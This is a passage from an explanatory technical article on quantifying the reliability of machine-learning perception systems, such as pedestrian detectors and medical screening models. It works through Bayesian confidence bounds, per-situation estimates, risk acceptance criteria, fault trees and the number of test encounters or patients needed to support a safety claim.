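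The other two sets of points show the same discrepancy, and the table is identical in the preprint and the accepted manuscript. The column heading is probably wrong, because independent errors in 62,500 cells would largely cancel and leave a very small standard deviation. But anyone who takes the heading literally will calculate a bound almost twice as high.

### Seven assumptions

Dong and colleagues list seven assumptions behind their estimate and discuss the weaknesses of several. The table adds some examples from roads and clinics.

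| Assumption | Where it may fail |
|---|---|
| 1. Inputs with different correct labels are at least some distance apart, and the existing data show how far | New data may include a closer pair, such as a scan with a very faint lesion and one without |
| 2. The data follow the operational profile | Developers often collect similar numbers of each class |
| 3. All inputs in a small enough cell have the same correct label | The estimated distance in assumption 1 is too large |
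| 4. The model does better than random guessing in every cell | The training data lacked a group, such as wheelchair users |
| 5. All inputs within a cell are equally likely | Blur and fog change neighbouring pixels together |
| 6. The estimates for different cells are independent | Neighbouring cells share the same recorded points |
| 7. For images, most of the uncertainty comes from testing only a sample of cells | The compressed features may give a poor picture of the operational profile |

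Assumption 4 is the most worrying for safety. Suppose a cell with no recorded data covers images of a wheelchair user, and a detector finds the person in 40% of them. The method takes the detector's most common answer, "no pedestrian", as the correct label, so it counts the 40% of correct detections as errors and the 60% of misses as successes. If the detector missed the person every time, the cell's estimated error rate would be zero. With two possible answers, an empty cell's estimated error rate can never exceed 50%, however bad the model is. A developer can avoid this by having people label images from the empty cells, but only for a small fraction of the cells.

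Assumption 6 affects the upper bound more than the estimate. With 62,500 cells, completely dependent errors could make the standard deviation up to 250 times larger (the square root of 62,500). If the printed 0.000004 is a standard deviation, this could raise the bound for the main example from 0.0049 to about 0.0069.

A robustness proof can replace the random samples in a cell only if it covers nearly all of that cell. Dong and colleagues note that the region a verifier can prove robust is normally smaller than their cells, and a cautious developer would count everything outside it as an error. For a digit image with 784 pixels, a proof that covers half of the allowed change to each pixel covers only 0.5⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10⁻²³⁶ of the cell's volume, and one that covers 99% of the allowed change still covers only 0.04%.

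### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor can also start from a run of trials without failure, which requires no cells. Suppose the failure probability must be at most 0.001, a target that has to come from the acceptable level of risk, and the system passes 2,000 independent trials. A system with a failure probability just above 0.001 would pass them all with a probability of about 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 13.5%. To get from this figure to the probability that the system meets the target, the assessor needs Bayes' rule and a prior, which states how likely each possible failure probability was before the trials.

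Nobody can justify a complete prior for a neural network. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only that, before the trials, the assessor has confidence t that the failure probability is at most e, where e is lower than the target p. The assessor then uses the least favourable prior consistent with this belief. That prior puts probability t on e, the highest failure probability within the bound, and the remaining 1 − t just above p, because a system that is only slightly too unreliable is the most likely to pass the trials by luck.

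After n trials without failure, Bayes' rule gives a confidence of at least

t(1 − e)ⁿ ÷ [t(1 − e)ⁿ + (1 − t)(1 − p)ⁿ]

that the failure probability is at most p. With e = 0.00001, p = 0.001, n = 2,000 and t = 0.9, this is 0.882 ÷ (0.882 + 0.0135), or 98.5%.

| Trials without failure | t = 0.1 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 50.0% | 90.0% |
| 1,000 | 23.0% | 72.9% | 96.0% |
| 2,000 | 44.6% | 87.9% | 98.5% |
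| 5,000 | 94.0% | 99.3% | 99.9% |

After 2,000 trials the result still depends mostly on t, but after 5,000 even a sceptic with t = 0.1 reaches 94% confidence. The result also depends on e. Few assessors would give even odds that a camera-based detector errs less than once in 100,000 encounters. If the assessor can defend t = 0.5 only for e = 0.0005, confidence after 2,000 trials is 73.1% instead of 87.9%.

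With t = 0.9 and the same two possible failure probabilities, a single failure in 2,000 trials leaves a confidence of only about 39%, and other priors that agree with the assessor's statement would give even less. One failure in 2,000 is half the permitted rate, but a failure in that many trials is very unlikely if the true failure probability is 0.00001, so it is strong evidence against the belief that produced the high confidence.

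Coverage, mutation scores and proofs can affect the result only through t. An assessor who sees a full situation grid, a strong mutation score and many proofs may reasonably choose a higher t than one who sees none, but no formula converts a mutation score of 80% into a value of t. The assessor also must not count the same evidence twice. If the assessor chose t = 0.9 because of good results on 2,000 images, those images can't also serve as the 2,000 trials.

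Dong and colleagues suggest using their cell model to supply the prior knowledge that earlier Bayesian work on self-driving cars required. This would replace a judgement with a calculation, but the calculation's reliability depends on seven assumptions. If the cell model gives 97.5% confidence in an upper bound, and the assessor thinks there is an 80% chance that the assumptions are good enough, a cautious value of t for that bound is 0.8 × 0.975 = 0.78.

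The trials must also be independent, follow the operational profile and use the same version of the system. At 30 frames a second, a car's camera produces 2,000 frames in just over a minute. If the detector finds a pedestrian in one frame, it will probably find the same pedestrian in the next, so that minute may count as only a few trials. It is better to count each encounter with a pedestrian as one trial, but 2,000 varied encounters take far longer to collect. Someone must also judge every result correctly. In Littlewood and Wright's example, passing tests lowered the expert's confidence because of doubt about those judgements.

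### Separate estimates for each situation

A single failure probability can hide a dangerous situation in the same way that average accuracy can. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, therefore keep a separate estimate for each combination of conditions, such as fog at dawn. They express each one in subjective logic, a method that divides belief in a claim into support, opposition and uncertainty. If a detector finds r people and misses s, then:

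support = r ÷ (r + s + 2)

opposition = s ÷ (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

The expected detection rate is the support plus the uncertainty multiplied by a starting guess, usually 0.5. With no data, the uncertainty is 1, so the expected rate equals the guess.

Herd and colleagues tried this on an object detector trained on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 American driving images. These are the results for people.

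| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The overall figure is almost no guide to performance in fog at dawn or dusk, because only 22 of the 24,650 people appeared in those conditions. A 95% interval for the detection rate there runs from about 10% to 44%, so even its upper end is far below the average. Several of the 22 may have been in the same picture, though, in which case the interval should be wider.

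Herd and colleagues also weighted each situation by how often it occurred and combined the results. The expected rate was still 65.3%, but the uncertainty was 21 times that of the simple total. The extra uncertainty comes from the rare situations and from doubt about how often each situation occurs. The method doesn't change the overall estimate unless the developer has reason to use different weights, for example because the car will drive in a foggier city.

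In service, the car may not know which situation it is in. If the software puts the probability of rain at 0.8, a missed pedestrian counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather. This is a sensible way to divide the evidence, but mistakes about the weather can badly distort the figures for rare situations. Suppose the software wrongly records 1% of the clear-day observations as fog at dawn or dusk. These 42 observations outnumber the 22 real ones and raise the expected detection rate from 25% to about 51%. The uncertainty falls from 0.083 to 0.030, so the estimate seems more reliable even though it is less accurate. Herd and colleagues ran a similar test and concluded that such errors mainly make the situations look more alike. This is a serious problem for a developer who has to decide whether to allow driving in fog.

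The starting guess matters most where data are scarcest. Only one truck appeared in fog at night, and the detector missed it. A starting guess of 0.5 then gives an expected detection rate of 33%, while an optimistic guess of 0.9 gives 60%. Herd and colleagues rightly treat the high uncertainty as a reason to collect more data, but a safety case that quoted only the expected rate would be misleading.

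A car could also update its estimate while driving. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) proposes this for automated valet parking. The method starts with a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and traces its causes to measurable conditions, such as light, rain and visibility. A Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables linked by conditional probabilities, combines these conditions with uncertainty about the data and the model. The car enters its current measurements into the network, which returns an expected level of performance and a variance.

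They also use simulated drives to learn the limits within which the car should operate. An engineer should review the learned rules, because a rule may fit the simulated drives but make no physical sense. For example, one of the rules they print appears to permit driving at over 57 km/h in heavy rain when visibility is 2.6 km or less, but to forbid it when visibility is better.

### Calculating confidence in the whole argument

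Some researchers calculate confidence in an entire safety case by assigning a number to each piece of evidence and combining the numbers into one for the top claim. Many use Dempster–Shafer theory or subjective logic, which partly draws on it. Dempster–Shafer theory lets an assessor leave some belief uncommitted, so weak evidence for a claim doesn't have to count as evidence against it.

The result can depend more on the method of combining evidence than on the evidence itself. In an example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor thinks a patient has meningitis with probability 0.99 and a brain tumour with probability 0.01. Another doctor gives concussion 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. Dempster's rule, one such method, discards the combinations that conflict. This leaves only the tumour, with a probability of 1, even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

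The combined confidence can also depend on how the developer divides the argument into claims. If a top claim needs ten independent sub-claims and the assessor has 90% confidence in each, the combined confidence is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%. If the developer merges them into five broader claims and the assessor again gives each 90%, it is 59%. People often give round figures like these without adjusting for how much each claim covers.

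Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed such methods in 2017 and found little evidence that they give trustworthy results. The inventors had usually shown one example with a plausible answer, without testing the method in a controlled experiment. Graydon and Holloway produced other examples with implausible answers, and concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone relied on them to approve a critical system.

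One reply is that assessors who avoid numbers still have to weigh the same doubts, only less openly. Two assessors who choose t = 0.9 and t = 0.5 can at least see how much they disagree and discuss why. This is a good reason to write the judgements down, but it doesn't show that multiplying them produces a reliable probability.

A more modest approach is to calculate probabilities only where there are data. Herd and colleagues consider it infeasible to provide complete statistical evidence for a whole driving system, and note that current safety cases combine numbers for selected components with verbal reasoning for the rest. For a pedestrian detector, the developer could report the number of encounters and failures in each situation, with an interval for each failure probability. The developer would still have to argue in words for the side claims about the list of situations and the labels.

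## How is a performance threshold derived from an acceptable risk?

A failure probability of 1 in 1,000 may be excellent for a program that flags blurred photographs but far too high for one that brakes for pedestrians. To judge whether a failure probability is low enough, the developer needs an acceptance criterion, the level of risk that the whole system must not exceed. The developer derives the threshold for a single component from that criterion. Engineers and regulators choose the criterion by one of several principles.

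| Principle | What the developer must show | Where people use it |
|---|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Any further reduction in risk would cost far more than it is worth | British safety law, including nuclear power |
| Globally at least equivalent (GALE) | The system is at least as safe as comparable existing ones | French railways |
| Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) | The system adds no significant risk for the group with the lowest natural death rate | Railways, especially in Germany |
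| Positive risk balance | The system causes less harm, on average, than human drivers | Automated driving |
| Substantial equivalence | The device is as safe and effective as one already on the market | Medical devices in the United States |

ALARP is the only one of these that takes cost into account. Under a 1949 British court ruling, an employer must reduce a risk unless the money, time or trouble involved is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), refers to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations that sorted risks into three regions. Some risks are unacceptable whatever the benefit, some are so low that regulators normally ask for nothing more, and those in between are tolerable only if they are ALARP. HSE has said that the limits for nuclear power do not automatically apply to other industries,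 so a car maker can't simply copy them.

For automated vehicles, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW used a positive risk balance for a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The rule has the form

k × (injuries per hour with the system) < (injuries per hour with human drivers)

where k is a safety factor greater than 1. The developer applies it separately to all injuries, to severe or fatal ones, and to deaths. In their example, human drivers cause 750 slight injuries, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours. The limit for severe or fatal injuries is therefore 150 ÷ 10⁹, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, divided by k. They warn that they chose their numbers for clarity and not for realism.

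Dong and colleagues see comparison with average human performance as a promising way to set the safety target for many machine-learning systems. But the targets they cite for self-driving cars range from as safe as a human driver to a hundred times safer, so agreeing to use human performance as the baseline does not determine the threshold.

### Where the principles disagree

A system can pass under one principle and fail under another. For example, a hypothetical traffic-jam system might cause two deaths per 100 million hours, with each victim the car's only occupant. Someone who used it for 300 hours a year would have a 6 in a million yearly risk of dying in it. If the safest age group has a natural death rate of 2 in 10,000 a year and the regulator lets a new system add a twentieth of that, the limit is 10 in a million. The system would pass under MEM but fail under a positive risk balance,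 because the human drivers in BMW's example cause only one death per 100 million hours.

Suppose the developer cuts the rate to 0.5 deaths per 100 million hours, half the human rate. Under ALARP, the developer may still have to reduce the risk further. If each car drives for 5,000 hours in its life, a change that halves the remaining risk prevents 0.0000125 deaths per car. A software fix at £20 per car would cost £1.6 million per death prevented. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the developer has to make the fix. An extra sensor at £500 per car would cost £40 million per death prevented, and the developer could reasonably refuse to add it.

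European rules for medical devices are stricter on this point. They require manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", which is meant to stop them from using cost as an excuse.

A positive risk balance also allows harm to shift from one group to another. If human drivers kill eight occupants and two pedestrians in some period, and the automated system kills three occupants and four pedestrians, total deaths fall from ten to seven but pedestrian deaths double. The pedestrians did not choose the system and do not benefit from its comfort. To avoid this, a developer has to set a limit for each group as well as for the total.

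The threshold also depends on which human drivers the system is compared with, and on which roads. The average for human drivers includes drunk and exhausted ones, so beating it is easier than beating a careful driver. Werling and colleagues point out that restricting the system to easier roads can make the criterion stricter, because human drivers also have fewer accidents there.

Substantial equivalence has a different weakness. It compares a device with an earlier one and sets no absolute limit on harm. If each new device may be two percentage points less sensitive than the one before, sensitivity can fall from 90% to 80% over five generations without any single drop looking serious. Substantial equivalence applies to only one route to the American market, although Dong and colleagues describe it as a requirement for new medical devices in general. A device with no suitable predecessor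 has to take another route.

### From a risk budget to one encounter

Here is an illustrative calculation for a pedestrian detector. Suppose the car may injure pedestrians through missed detections at most once in ten million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour). It meets a pedestrian it must brake for once in 100 hours. If the detector misses the pedestrian, there is a 1% chance that the other safeguards, such as a radar, fail as well. The allowed probability of a miss is

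allowed harm per hour ÷ (encounters per hour × chance that the other safeguards also fail)

= 10⁻⁷ ÷ (0.01 × 0.01) = 0.001

The detector may therefore miss the pedestrian in at most 1 in 1,000 encounters. This cautiously assumes that a pedestrian is injured whenever all the safeguards miss them.

The 1% has to be the chance that the safeguards fail *given that the detector has missed the pedestrian*. A radar might fail in 1% of all encounters but in 10% of those where the camera fails, because both have trouble with a child half hidden behind a parked van. With 10% in the formula, the limit tightens tenfold, to 1 miss in 10,000 encounters. The developer can't get the 10% from separate tests of the camera and the radar, only from tests that record both in the same encounters.

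The acceptable risk also has to be divided among all hazards. If the limit for the whole car is 10⁻⁷ per hour, the share for missed pedestrians may be only a tenth of that, which again makes the threshold ten times stricter.

Werling and colleagues divide the budget among hazard scenarios with a similar formula:

injuries per hour = scenarios per hour × P(wrong reaction) × P(collision) × P(injury)

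In one scenario, a vehicle has stopped between two lanes and the car ahead steers around it. Data from customers' cars suggest that this happens once in 50 hours. A car that doesn't react will always collide, and a tenth of those collisions are fatal. With a budget of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, a tenth of the human rate in the example, the car may fail to react with a probability of at most

10⁻⁹ ÷ (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

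or once in two million encounters.

Some hazards need no such threshold. A tree falling between the car and the vehicle ahead is so rare (6 × 10⁻⁹ per hour) that BMW's method treats the risk as acceptable and requires no reaction. An automatic lane change, by contrast, might need a lower failure rate than the planned sensors can achieve. In that example, the safety engineers advise removing the feature.

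False alarms need a separate limit, expressed per hour because they can happen at any time. If one false emergency stop in 100 injures someone, a budget of 10⁻⁷ injuries per hour allows one false stop in 100,000 hours. At 30 frames a second, that is one in about 11 billion frames. No detector could meet that limit frame by frame, which again rules out braking on a single frame.

Car makers also have to assign each requirement an integrity level, which determines how rigorous their development methods must be. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, bases these levels on allowed failure probabilities, and its strictest band is 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. The stopped-vehicle scenario, at 1 in two million, is well below that range. Under ISO 26262, engineers instead look up the scenario's exposure, controllability and severity in tables, which give it level B, the second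 lowest of four. Integrity levels are meant to guard against programming and hardware faults, so they are a poor substitute for a measured threshold.

### From an encounter to a camera frame

Developers usually test detectors on single images, so they need a limit per frame. Suppose an encounter fails only if the detector misses the pedestrian in five consecutive frames. If the misses are independent and each has probability q, the encounter fails with probability q⁵. Setting q⁵ = 0.001 gives q of about 0.25. If the detector always misses the pedestrian in either all five frames or none, the encounter fails with probability q, so q must be 0.001.

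| Chance that the other safeguards also fail | Allowed misses per encounter | Per-frame limit, independent frames | Per-frame limit, fully dependent frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 25% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 16% | 0.01% |

In the first row, the assumption about dependence changes the threshold by a factor of 250, which is a bigger effect than requiring the car to be a hundred times safer than a normal one.

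Real detectors fall between the two extremes. A detector might miss 5% of frames. If 1% of those misses come from encounters in which every frame fails for the same reason, such as an unusual silhouette, the detector misses 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 of encounters and meets the limit of 0.001. If 10% do, it misses 0.005, which is five times the limit. Per-frame accuracy is the same in both cases, so the developer can distinguish them only by testing on video and counting missed encounters. A per-frame threshold is then useful mainly as a quick check during development.

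### Hazard analysis and fault trees

Using the formulas above requires a list of hazards and the failures that lead to them. Dong and colleagues show how to identify both for a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and cables.

1. The team carries out a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). They take each flow of data in the vehicle and ask what would happen if it were "too late", had the "wrong value" or had "no value". For the flow from object detection to path planning, a wrong value may come from a misclassification. The vehicle might then get too close to a pipeline or hit it.
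2. They write each hazard as a chain of events, from the first cause to the final consequence.
3. They join the chains into a fault tree. The unwanted event, such as losing a safe distance, is at the top, and the component failures are at the bottom. An "AND" gate means that all the failures below it must happen, and an "OR" gate means that any one is enough.
4. They set a limit for the top event and try out different failure probabilities for the components until the limit holds and each component's share looks achievable.

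Suppose, using invented numbers, that it is acceptable for the vehicle to lose its safe distance in at most 1 of 1,000 missions. This happens if the propulsion fails, which has a probability of 0.0004 per mission, or if the classifier is wrong and the backup acoustic guidance also fails. The second case can therefore have a probability of at most 0.001 − 0.0004 = 0.0006. If the acoustic guidance fails in 2% of the missions where the classifier is wrong, the classifier can be wrong in at most 0.0006 ÷ 0.02 = 3% of missions.

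Many other divisions would satisfy the same limit. If the guidance were improved to fail only 1% of the time, the classifier could be wrong in 6% of missions. This flexibility lets engineers spend money where it reduces risk most, but it also gives a developer whose classifier performs poorly an incentive to make optimistic assumptions about the guidance. Werling and colleagues likewise expect to shift shares of the risk budget between scenarios as they learn how well the system performs. Any such shift requires evidence that the part given the stricter limit can meet it.

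Dong and colleagues never give a figure for the whole system, which is the top of their tree. They wanted to compare the vehicle with human divers and remote operators, but data on how often people make mistakes in this work are lacking, and they urge the industry to start collecting them. Without a figure for the whole system, the method shows how the components' limits relate to one another, but not whether 3% is strict enough.

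### How many encounters must the developer test?

A detector that misses pedestrians with probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of completing n independent encounters without a miss. If a test of n encounters produces no misses, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the true miss probability is below p only if (1 − p)ⁿ is 5% or less.

| Limit | Encounters without a miss | Driving time at one encounter per 100 hours |
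|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 300,000 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 3 million hours |

A single car driving day and night would take 34 years to collect the encounters required in the first row, so developers stage them on a test track or collect them from many cars.

A detector that only just meets the limit will almost certainly fail this test. One that misses 1 pedestrian in 2,000, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 encounters without a miss. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%. A developer can instead choose a test that allows one miss, which requires about 4,740 encounters, but has to make that choice before testing begins.

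The wording of the claim also changes the number of tests. Werling and colleagues estimate a failure probability as

(failures + 1) ÷ (trials + 2)

which is the average of the plausible values if every failure probability was equally likely beforehand. By this rule, 998 encounters without a miss are enough for an estimate of 1 in 1,000. After the same 998 encounters, the upper limit at 95% confidence is still about 3 in 1,000. Both calculations are correct, but a safety case that says "1 in 1,000" without saying which one it means leaves a factor of three open.

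### 275 million miles

The best-known calculation of this kind concerns whole cars. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The United States then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show this with 95% confidence, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph around the clock would take about 12 and a half years to drive that far.

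Waymo's driverless taxis passed 100 million miles in 2025, so long distances are now achievable. But a fleet's total combines many software versions, and most of the miles come from a few cities, so it is weaker evidence about a new version or a new city. A fleet that has driven this far will also have had some serious crashes, so the developer has to compare crash rates instead of counting failure-free miles.

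Less serious accidents provide evidence sooner. At the illustrative human rates in BMW's example, an automated fleet would have to drive this many hours without an event to show with 95% confidence that it matches human drivers.

| Event | Human rate per hour | Hours without an event |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.3 million |
| Severe or fatal injury | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 20 million |
| Death | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 300 million |

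Drawing conclusions about deaths from slight injuries requires the extra assumption that the automated car's accidents have the same mix of severities as human drivers' accidents. This would be false for a car that rarely scrapes a bumper but occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian while driving at full speed.

### Testing the parts instead of the whole

Werling and colleagues call the attempt to prove safety by driving alone the "approval trap", and propose testing redundant parts separately. In their example, a camera, a lidar (a laser scanner) and a radar each look for a pedestrian, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 encounters the three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. By the formula above, their failure probabilities are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The system fails if at least two sensors miss, and if their failures are independent the probability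 is

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

A developer who tested only the complete system would need about 100,000 stops without a failure to reach the same estimate, a hundred times as many. (A later example in the paper prints the three sensors' probabilities ten times too low.)

This reduction in testing could make even the stopped-vehicle scenario testable. Testing the complete system against the limit of 1 failure in two million encounters would take roughly two million trials. With three equally good and independent sensors, each is allowed to fail once in about 2,450 encounters, and about 2,450 trials without a miss would support that failure rate.

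This derivation assumes that the sensors fail independently, which the same 1,000 encounters can hardly test. Suppose that in 1 encounter in 10,000 something hides the pedestrian from two sensors at once. The system's failure probability is then about 0.00011, ten times the estimate, yet there is a 90% chance that the situation never comes up in 1,000 encounters. To address this, Werling and colleagues use sensors that work on different physical principles, train their networks on separate data and explicitly model shared causes such as rain, which shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the braking distance. They concede that the general models of dependent failure need parameters that are hard to estimate when failures are rare. The case for the threshold therefore requires less driving but relies more on judgement about shared causes.

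Simulation then combines the parts. For each run, a computer draws a speed, a position for the obstacle and a detection distance for each sensor, and calculates when the car brakes, how fast it hits the obstacle and how likely an injury is. The average injury probability over many runs is the risk of the scenario. The developer can also feed recorded sensor data from the track into each new version of the software instead of repeating the drives. Even a million simulated runs can't make the sensors' failure probabilities more certain, because those are estimated from the 1,000 real encounters. BMW's method also includes monitoring the cars in traffic after release and, if necessary, switching the system off on particular stretches of road.

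### A threshold for a screening system

In medicine, the equivalent of encounters per hour is prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease. It is used to derive thresholds for sensitivity, the share of diseased patients that the model detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients that it correctly clears.

In an invented example, a clinic screens 10,000 people, of whom 1% have the disease. If the clinic accepts at most 15 missed cases, the model has to find at least 85 of the 100 patients, so the sensitivity threshold is 85%. At another clinic, where 2% of the 10,000 people screened have the disease, the same limit requires a sensitivity of 92.5%.

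As with the car, the limit can be looser if there are other safeguards. If a doctor also reads every image and catches half of the cases that the model misses, the model could miss 30. But the doctor may catch fewer after seeing that the model marked an image as healthy, so the developer has to measure the share that doctors catch when they can see the model's answer.

The limit on false alarms depends on how harmful they are compared with a missed case. Suppose patients and doctors agree that one missed case is as bad as 50 false alarms, and that the clinic's present readers have a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%. For a model with a higher sensitivity to do no more harm in total than the readers, its false-alarm rate may be at most

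readers' false-alarm rate + 50 × (gain in sensitivity) × prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence)

If the model's sensitivity is 90%, its false positive rate can be at most 0.10 + 50 × 0.05 × 0.01 ÷ 0.99 = 12.5%, so its specificity must be at least 87.5%.

| Prevalence | Lowest acceptable specificity |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 89.7% |
| 1% | 87.5% |
| 10% | 62.2% |

A model with a specificity of 80% would therefore be acceptable in a specialist clinic, where one patient in ten is ill, but harmful in general screening. The required specificity also depends on how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case. If that number is only ten, the required specificity at 1% prevalence rises to 89.5%. Statistics can't determine the number, and patients, doctors and those who pay for the extra appointments may all give different ones.

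The same ratio determines when the model should refer a patient. Referral does less expected harm than not referring if the probability of disease is above 1 ÷ (1 + 50), or about 2%.

A limit on total harm shouldn't replace the limit on missed cases. A model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98% would miss 20 patients and raise 198 false alarms, for a total of 20 × 50 + 198 = 1,198 units of harm. The readers' total is 15 × 50 + 990 = 1,740. The model's total is lower, although it misses five more people with the disease.

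### How many patients must the developer test?

Suppose the model's true sensitivity is 90% and the developer wants to show that it is above 85%. The usual design accepts a 5% chance of passing a model whose sensitivity is only 85%, and an 80% chance of passing one at 90%. The number of diseased patients is then

n = [1.645 × √(0.85 × 0.15) + 0.842 × √(0.90 × 0.10)]² ÷ (0.90 − 0.85)² ≈ 282

The two constants come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The model has to find about 88.5% of these patients to pass, because a result just above 85% could easily be luck.

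The developer needs more patients when the model's true sensitivity is closer to the threshold. If the sensitivity is 87%, the number rises to about 1,900.

Testing on about 280 diseased patients seems manageable compared with driving 275 million miles because a screening model may miss one case in seven, while the car may miss only one pedestrian in a thousand. But at a prevalence of 1%, finding 280 diseased patients means screening about 28,000 people. Developers often take known cases from hospital archives instead, which is much faster, but archives may contain too many advanced cases that are easy to detect. A sample of 280 also supports only one claim about one population. To make the same claim separately for patients with subtle disease, or for each of four types of scanner, a developer needs about 280 diseased patients in every group.

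## How can a threshold for coverage, mutation score or robustness be justified?

A miss rate can be used directly in a risk calculation. If a car meets a pedestrian once every 100 hours and its detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, it misses one every 100,000 hours on average. Figures such as 90% coverage or a mutation score of 0.8 can't be used this way, because they measure the tests rather than the detector.

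A mutation score depends on the formula used to calculate it. *TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) describes a test set of four handwritten digits that scores 1 if a single misread image kills a mutant, but 0.25 if the developer counts killed classes, as Ma and colleagues do. This test set would pass a threshold of 0.8 under the first formula and fail it under the second, so the developer needs to specify the formula as well as justify the number.

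### A model that links the measure to failures

The strongest way to justify a threshold is to derive it from a model that includes the measure as a term. Probabilistic robustness, the share of random changes that do not cause an error, can be used in such a model. Suppose sensor noise may cause a vehicle to miss a pedestrian in at most 1 in 5,000 encounters, and serious noise occurs only at night, when 10% of encounters take place. Noise may then cause a miss in at most 0.0002 ÷ 0.1 = 0.2% of night encounters, so the threshold for robustness to night-time noise is 99.8%. The cell model by Dong and colleagues makes a similar calculation over thousands of small groups of inputs. The result is reliable only if the operational profile and the noise model are accurate.

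A developer can derive a threshold for situation coverage from the acceptable miss probability by limiting how often untested situations occur. If the developer cautiously assumes that the detector always fails in untested situations, the share of encounters that involve those situations is also their contribution to the miss probability. If the limit is 1 miss in 1,000 encounters and half of that is reserved for untested situations, they may make up at most 0.05% of encounters. This is a better threshold than "90% of cells" because the missing 10% of cells could account for almost no encounters or for a third of them. However, it requires a complete list of situations and a good estimate of how often each occurs.

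No comparable model exists for neuron coverage, which has shown weak and contradictory correlations with errors.

### Calibration on known faults

Without a model, a developer can measure how many known faults a test set detects. The faults can come from earlier versions of the system, or the developer can insert ("seed") them. In ordinary software, seeded faults are a reasonable substitute for real ones. *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) examined 357 real faults in five Java programs and found that mutation scores correlated with detection of these faults more strongly than statement coverage did.

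Suppose a developer seeds 20 faults in a pedestrian detector and the test set detects 18. The observed detection rate is 90%, but 20 faults are a small sample. The 95% lower bound is the rate p at which a result of 18 or better would occur only 5% of the time:

190p¹⁸(1 − p)² + 20p¹⁹(1 − p) + p²⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.72

The developer can therefore claim a detection rate of at least 72%. With 90 detected out of 100, the bound would be 84%.

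This bound applies only to faults like those seeded. If all 20 were labelling mistakes, it provides no evidence about a detector trained on data without wheelchair users. The faults must also differ, because 20 versions of the same mistake provide little more evidence than one.

To connect the detection rate to risk, the developer also needs the probability c that the detector had a serious fault before the test. If the tests detect such a fault with probability d and they find nothing, the remaining probability is

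c(1 − d) ÷ [c(1 − d) + 1 − c]

With c = 10% and d = 72%, this is about 3%. The value of c is a judgement, though a record of how many earlier versions had serious faults would help to set it.

Seeding faults and retraining take a lot of computing time, so Abbasishahkoo and colleagues predict the detection rate from a score that takes less computation.

1. Collect the training images that the network gets wrong and group them by similarity. Treat each group as one fault.
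2. Draw many subsets of the training images, 300 of each size. Record each subset's score and the share of faults it detects, meaning the share of groups from which it contains at least one image.
3. Fit a curve that predicts the detection rate from the score.
4. Calculate the score of the real test set and read off the predicted detection rate, with a 95% interval.

A developer can also use the curve in reverse to set a threshold. If the tests must detect 80% of faults, the threshold is the lowest score at which the lower end of the interval reaches 80%.

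Abbasishahkoo and colleagues tried this on eight combinations of network and image dataset. Mutation scores gave the best predictions, with a typical error of 9 percentage points, compared with 17 and 18 for the two best coverage measures. The mutants were altered copies of the trained network, which critics consider unrealistic. A measure can therefore be useful after calibration even if its mutants don't resemble human mistakes.

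The curves differed greatly between networks, and most were far from straight. A score of 0.8 might correspond to a detection rate of 60% for one network and 95% for another, so a universal pass mark makes no sense. The developer also has to fit a new curve whenever the network changes. The method assumes that the test images resemble the training images and, like DeepCrime's score, can't reveal a group missing from both sets.

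### Testing until nothing new appears

A developer could also stop testing when more tests reveal no new kind of hazardous behaviour. The developer would need to count the kinds of hazardous behaviour, because a coverage score can level off much earlier, as neuron coverage does when a few images activate almost every neuron.

For example, a team might find 14 kinds of missed pedestrian in its first 5,000 encounters, such as people behind parked vans or people in dark clothes at night. It fixes them or adds safeguards, and decides in advance to test another 3,000 encounters. If no new kind of miss appears, the team can say with 95% confidence that unknown kinds occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters. This claim is useful under ISO 21448, which requires developers to reduce the number of unsafe scenarios they don't know about.

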